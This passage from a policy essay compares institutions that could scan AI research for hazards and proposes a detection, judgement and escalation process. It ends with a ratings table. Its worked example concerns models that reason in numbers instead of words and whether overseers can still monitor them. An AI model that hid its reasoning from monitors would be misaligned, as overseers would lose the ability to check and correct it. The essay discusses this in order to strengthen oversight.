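But a qualified alert has to be about a model. The Act does not apply to research and development before a model goes on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that developers use only for research. Panel members worried about reasoning in numbers could not send an alert about 20 academic papers. They would have to wait until a company sold a model that used the method, and most of the lead time would be gone by then.

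The UN panel has the widest membership but the least power. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, with 40 experts who serve as individuals. It is to publish a yearly summary of existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, covering only non-military uses and without telling governments what to do. The panel could alert countries without their own AI institute to a hazard, but a yearly report is too slow a way to detect hazards, and the panel cannot test models or stop projects.

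Public bodies would make good owners because they can hold classified information, and some have legal powers or work closely with someone who does. A government can also fund tedious work for ten years. But all four of these bodies are set up to study models or summarise evidence, so making one of them responsible for scanning research would require a new mandate and probably new staff.

Ministers can also change a body's purpose. In 2025 both the British and American institutes dropped "Safety" from their names, and both governments put more emphasis on national security. That emphasis suits a scan for research that could enable cyberattacks, but is a poorer fit for research that makes models harder to oversee, where the harm might come from a domestic company with no hostile intent. Governments may also want to use a hazardous technique themselves, as the defence agencies' dual aims show.

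### Independent groups

CSET already has the closest thing to a suitable tool, its public map of research clusters. Its analysts have mostly used the map to track growth and national competition, and they do not appear to publish regular alerts about hazards.

Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks the computing power, data and money behind AI models and keeps a public database of the models. This work would help forecast when a hazardous method might become affordable. If a method needs 100 times more computing power than a university has, horizon scanners can watch the few companies able to pay for it. The warning is more urgent if a student could run the method on one rented chip.

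Besides testing models, METR reviews companies' own risk assessments, sometimes with access to material that the public versions omit. It therefore sees more of what happens inside companies than any other independent group, but the companies decide how much to show it. The dispute over Korbak's contact with METR suggests that this access can be fragile even when both sides want some form of it.

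The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, brings together about 100 experts and has the backing of around 30 countries. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with two short updates in late 2025 because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report. The experts weigh evidence about risks that people already recognise, which makes the report a good model for the judging stage of a scan. But a scan also has to find risks that have too little evidence for such a report.

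These groups can set their own priorities and hire quickly, and a small team could start screening papers next month without waiting for a law. They can also publish findings that embarrass a company or a government. But they mostly see public research and cannot make anyone act on what they find.

Independence also depends on funding. OpenAI funded Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing models, and had access to most of the problems. Many of the mathematicians who wrote them did not know this until after OpenAI announced its results in December 2024, and Epoch AI later admitted that it should have been more open. Nothing suggests that the funding changed the problems, but people who flag research need a higher standard, because an author or a rival will look for a motive. A group that owned the scan should probably refuse money from AI companies and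 publish the names of all its large donors. Charitable donors have views about AI too, so having several would be safer than having one.

### Dividing the work

Since no candidate has everything the work requires, several people have proposed sharing it. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark argued that governments should build their own capacity to measure AI systems and follow research progress. They thought this would let officials act earlier and rely less on what companies told them.

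Joe O'Brien and colleagues, in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), proposed an early warning system modelled partly on the reporting of software flaws. Companies, outside testers and academics who discovered that a model had a dangerous ability, such as designing a pathogen, would report it to a single coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would pass the serious reports to agencies that could prepare a defence. The system would handle only abilities that had already been discovered, so somebody else would still have to search the literature for research directions that might lead to them.

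Combining these ideas with the EU's process gives a fairly simple arrangement:

1. **Detection.** An independent group screens new papers, code and grants every month and groups related flags into research directions.
2. **Judgement.** A standing panel scores the directions privately, discusses those with high or widely varying scores, and writes a short opinion within two weeks.
3. **Escalation.** If the panel thinks the danger is serious, it writes to a named government body, which must reply within 30 days and say what it will do.

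The group might notice a cluster of eight papers on models that reason in numbers instead of words. The panel would ask whether the method works on large models and whether anyone can still monitor them. It could then ask a public institute to test the method and a foundation to fund tools that translate the numbers into words. If one paper were enough for a flag, the official reply would come about 75 days after that paper appeared, even if it appeared the day after a monthly scan. The joint statement on readable reasoning came seven months after the Coconut paper.

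Separating the stages has other advantages. The people who find a direction would not decide how dangerous it is, so they would have less reason to defend having flagged it. Company employees could contribute their expertise to the panel without choosing what it discussed. If a company rejected the panel's opinion, the group could keep looking for hazardous directions.

One weakness of this arrangement is that a warning can get lost each time it changes hands. Nishi and colleagues found a similar problem at conferences, where a flag disappears when authors submit the paper elsewhere. The detection group should therefore keep a permanent private record of each flag, the panel's opinion and the official reply, and ask again when new papers appear.

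The group would cover public research fairly well, but it would miss almost everything that happens only inside companies unless employees had a safe way to contact the panel. Employees would need written permission from their employer and legal protection if the employer changed its mind. Even companies that refused to discuss how their models work might agree to this for a narrow set of questions, such as whether they can still read their models' reasoning.

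Relying on one detection group is also risky. If the group used a single language model and that model misclassified a new method, nobody later in the process would hear about the method. Two groups with different software would catch more. Screening takes few resources, and the panel could review both groups' flags together.

### Britain's scattered scanners

The UK shows what can go wrong when many organisations share this kind of work without a clear owner. Its government took up horizon scanning early. The government's science office had a dedicated centre from the mid-2000s, and several departments also ran their own scans. In 2013, a review for the Cabinet Office by Jon Day, chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee, found that the work was poorly coordinated and had too little influence on policy. Teams could study the same trend without knowing about each other, and their findings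 often failed to reach decision-makers.

The government responded with a central programme and a group of senior officials to oversee it. The following year, a committee of MPs complained that the programme involved too few people from outside government. Heo and Seo (2021), in *Anticipatory governance for newcomers*, compared foresight in four countries and concluded that it had been losing importance in the UK and the Netherlands since 2012. Their assessment relies heavily on their own judgement and on government documents, so it is weak evidence about causes. But the dates suggest that a new group of senior officials was not enough to sustain the work.

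Heo and Seo consider Finland the best example. The prime minister's office there publishes a report on the future once in each four-year parliamentary term, and a parliamentary committee reviews it. Ministries, research institutes and outside groups contribute and sometimes challenge the results. Finland shares the work among many bodies too, but the prime minister's office must produce each report and the committee must respond to it. The process continues after elections, so officials get practice. Four years between reports would be far too long for machine learning, but the duty to respond would be worth copying.

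Machine learning could easily repeat the British problem. If a paper described a model that designs toxic molecules, the UK's AI Security Institute might study the model, the defence ministry the weapon, health officials the treatment and the government's science office the long-term trend. Each could reasonably assume that another was dealing with the risk. The same could happen internationally if the EU panel, the UN panel and several national institutes all received the same warning.

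Someone should own the whole process, even if others do most of the work. The owner would keep the list of open flags, set deadlines for replies and publish how many went unanswered. An independent group seems the best choice, because it could begin soon and would have no product or policy to protect. It would need a written agreement with at least one government, since officials could otherwise ignore it. It would also need funding for several years, so that it would still exist when a slow hazard arrived.

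The table rates each candidate on the six needs as of December 2026. The ratings are judgements, and the single row for public bodies hides large differences between them.

| Candidate | Sight of research | Technical skill | Independence | Speed | Keeping secrets | Authority to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conferences | Fair: submitted papers, often already public | Good on methods, mixed on hazards | Fair: reviewers judge peers and rivals | Poor: tied to yearly deadlines | Fair: flags can stay private | Weak: can reject, but authors can publish elsewhere |
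| arXiv | Good for preprints, none for company secrets | Fair: experts, with a minute per paper | Good | Good: checks papers daily | Good before posting | Weak: can decline a paper |
| AI companies | Excellent for their own work, poor for rivals' | Excellent | Poor | Excellent if managers agree | Excellent | Strong over their own projects only |
| Public bodies | Fair: public papers and some unreleased models | Good in the best institutes | Fair: priorities change with governments | Fair for tests, poor for yearly reports | Good | Strong in the EU for models, weak for research |
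| Independent groups | Fair: mostly public work | Good | Good if funding is varied and open | Good | Fair: depends on the group | None |
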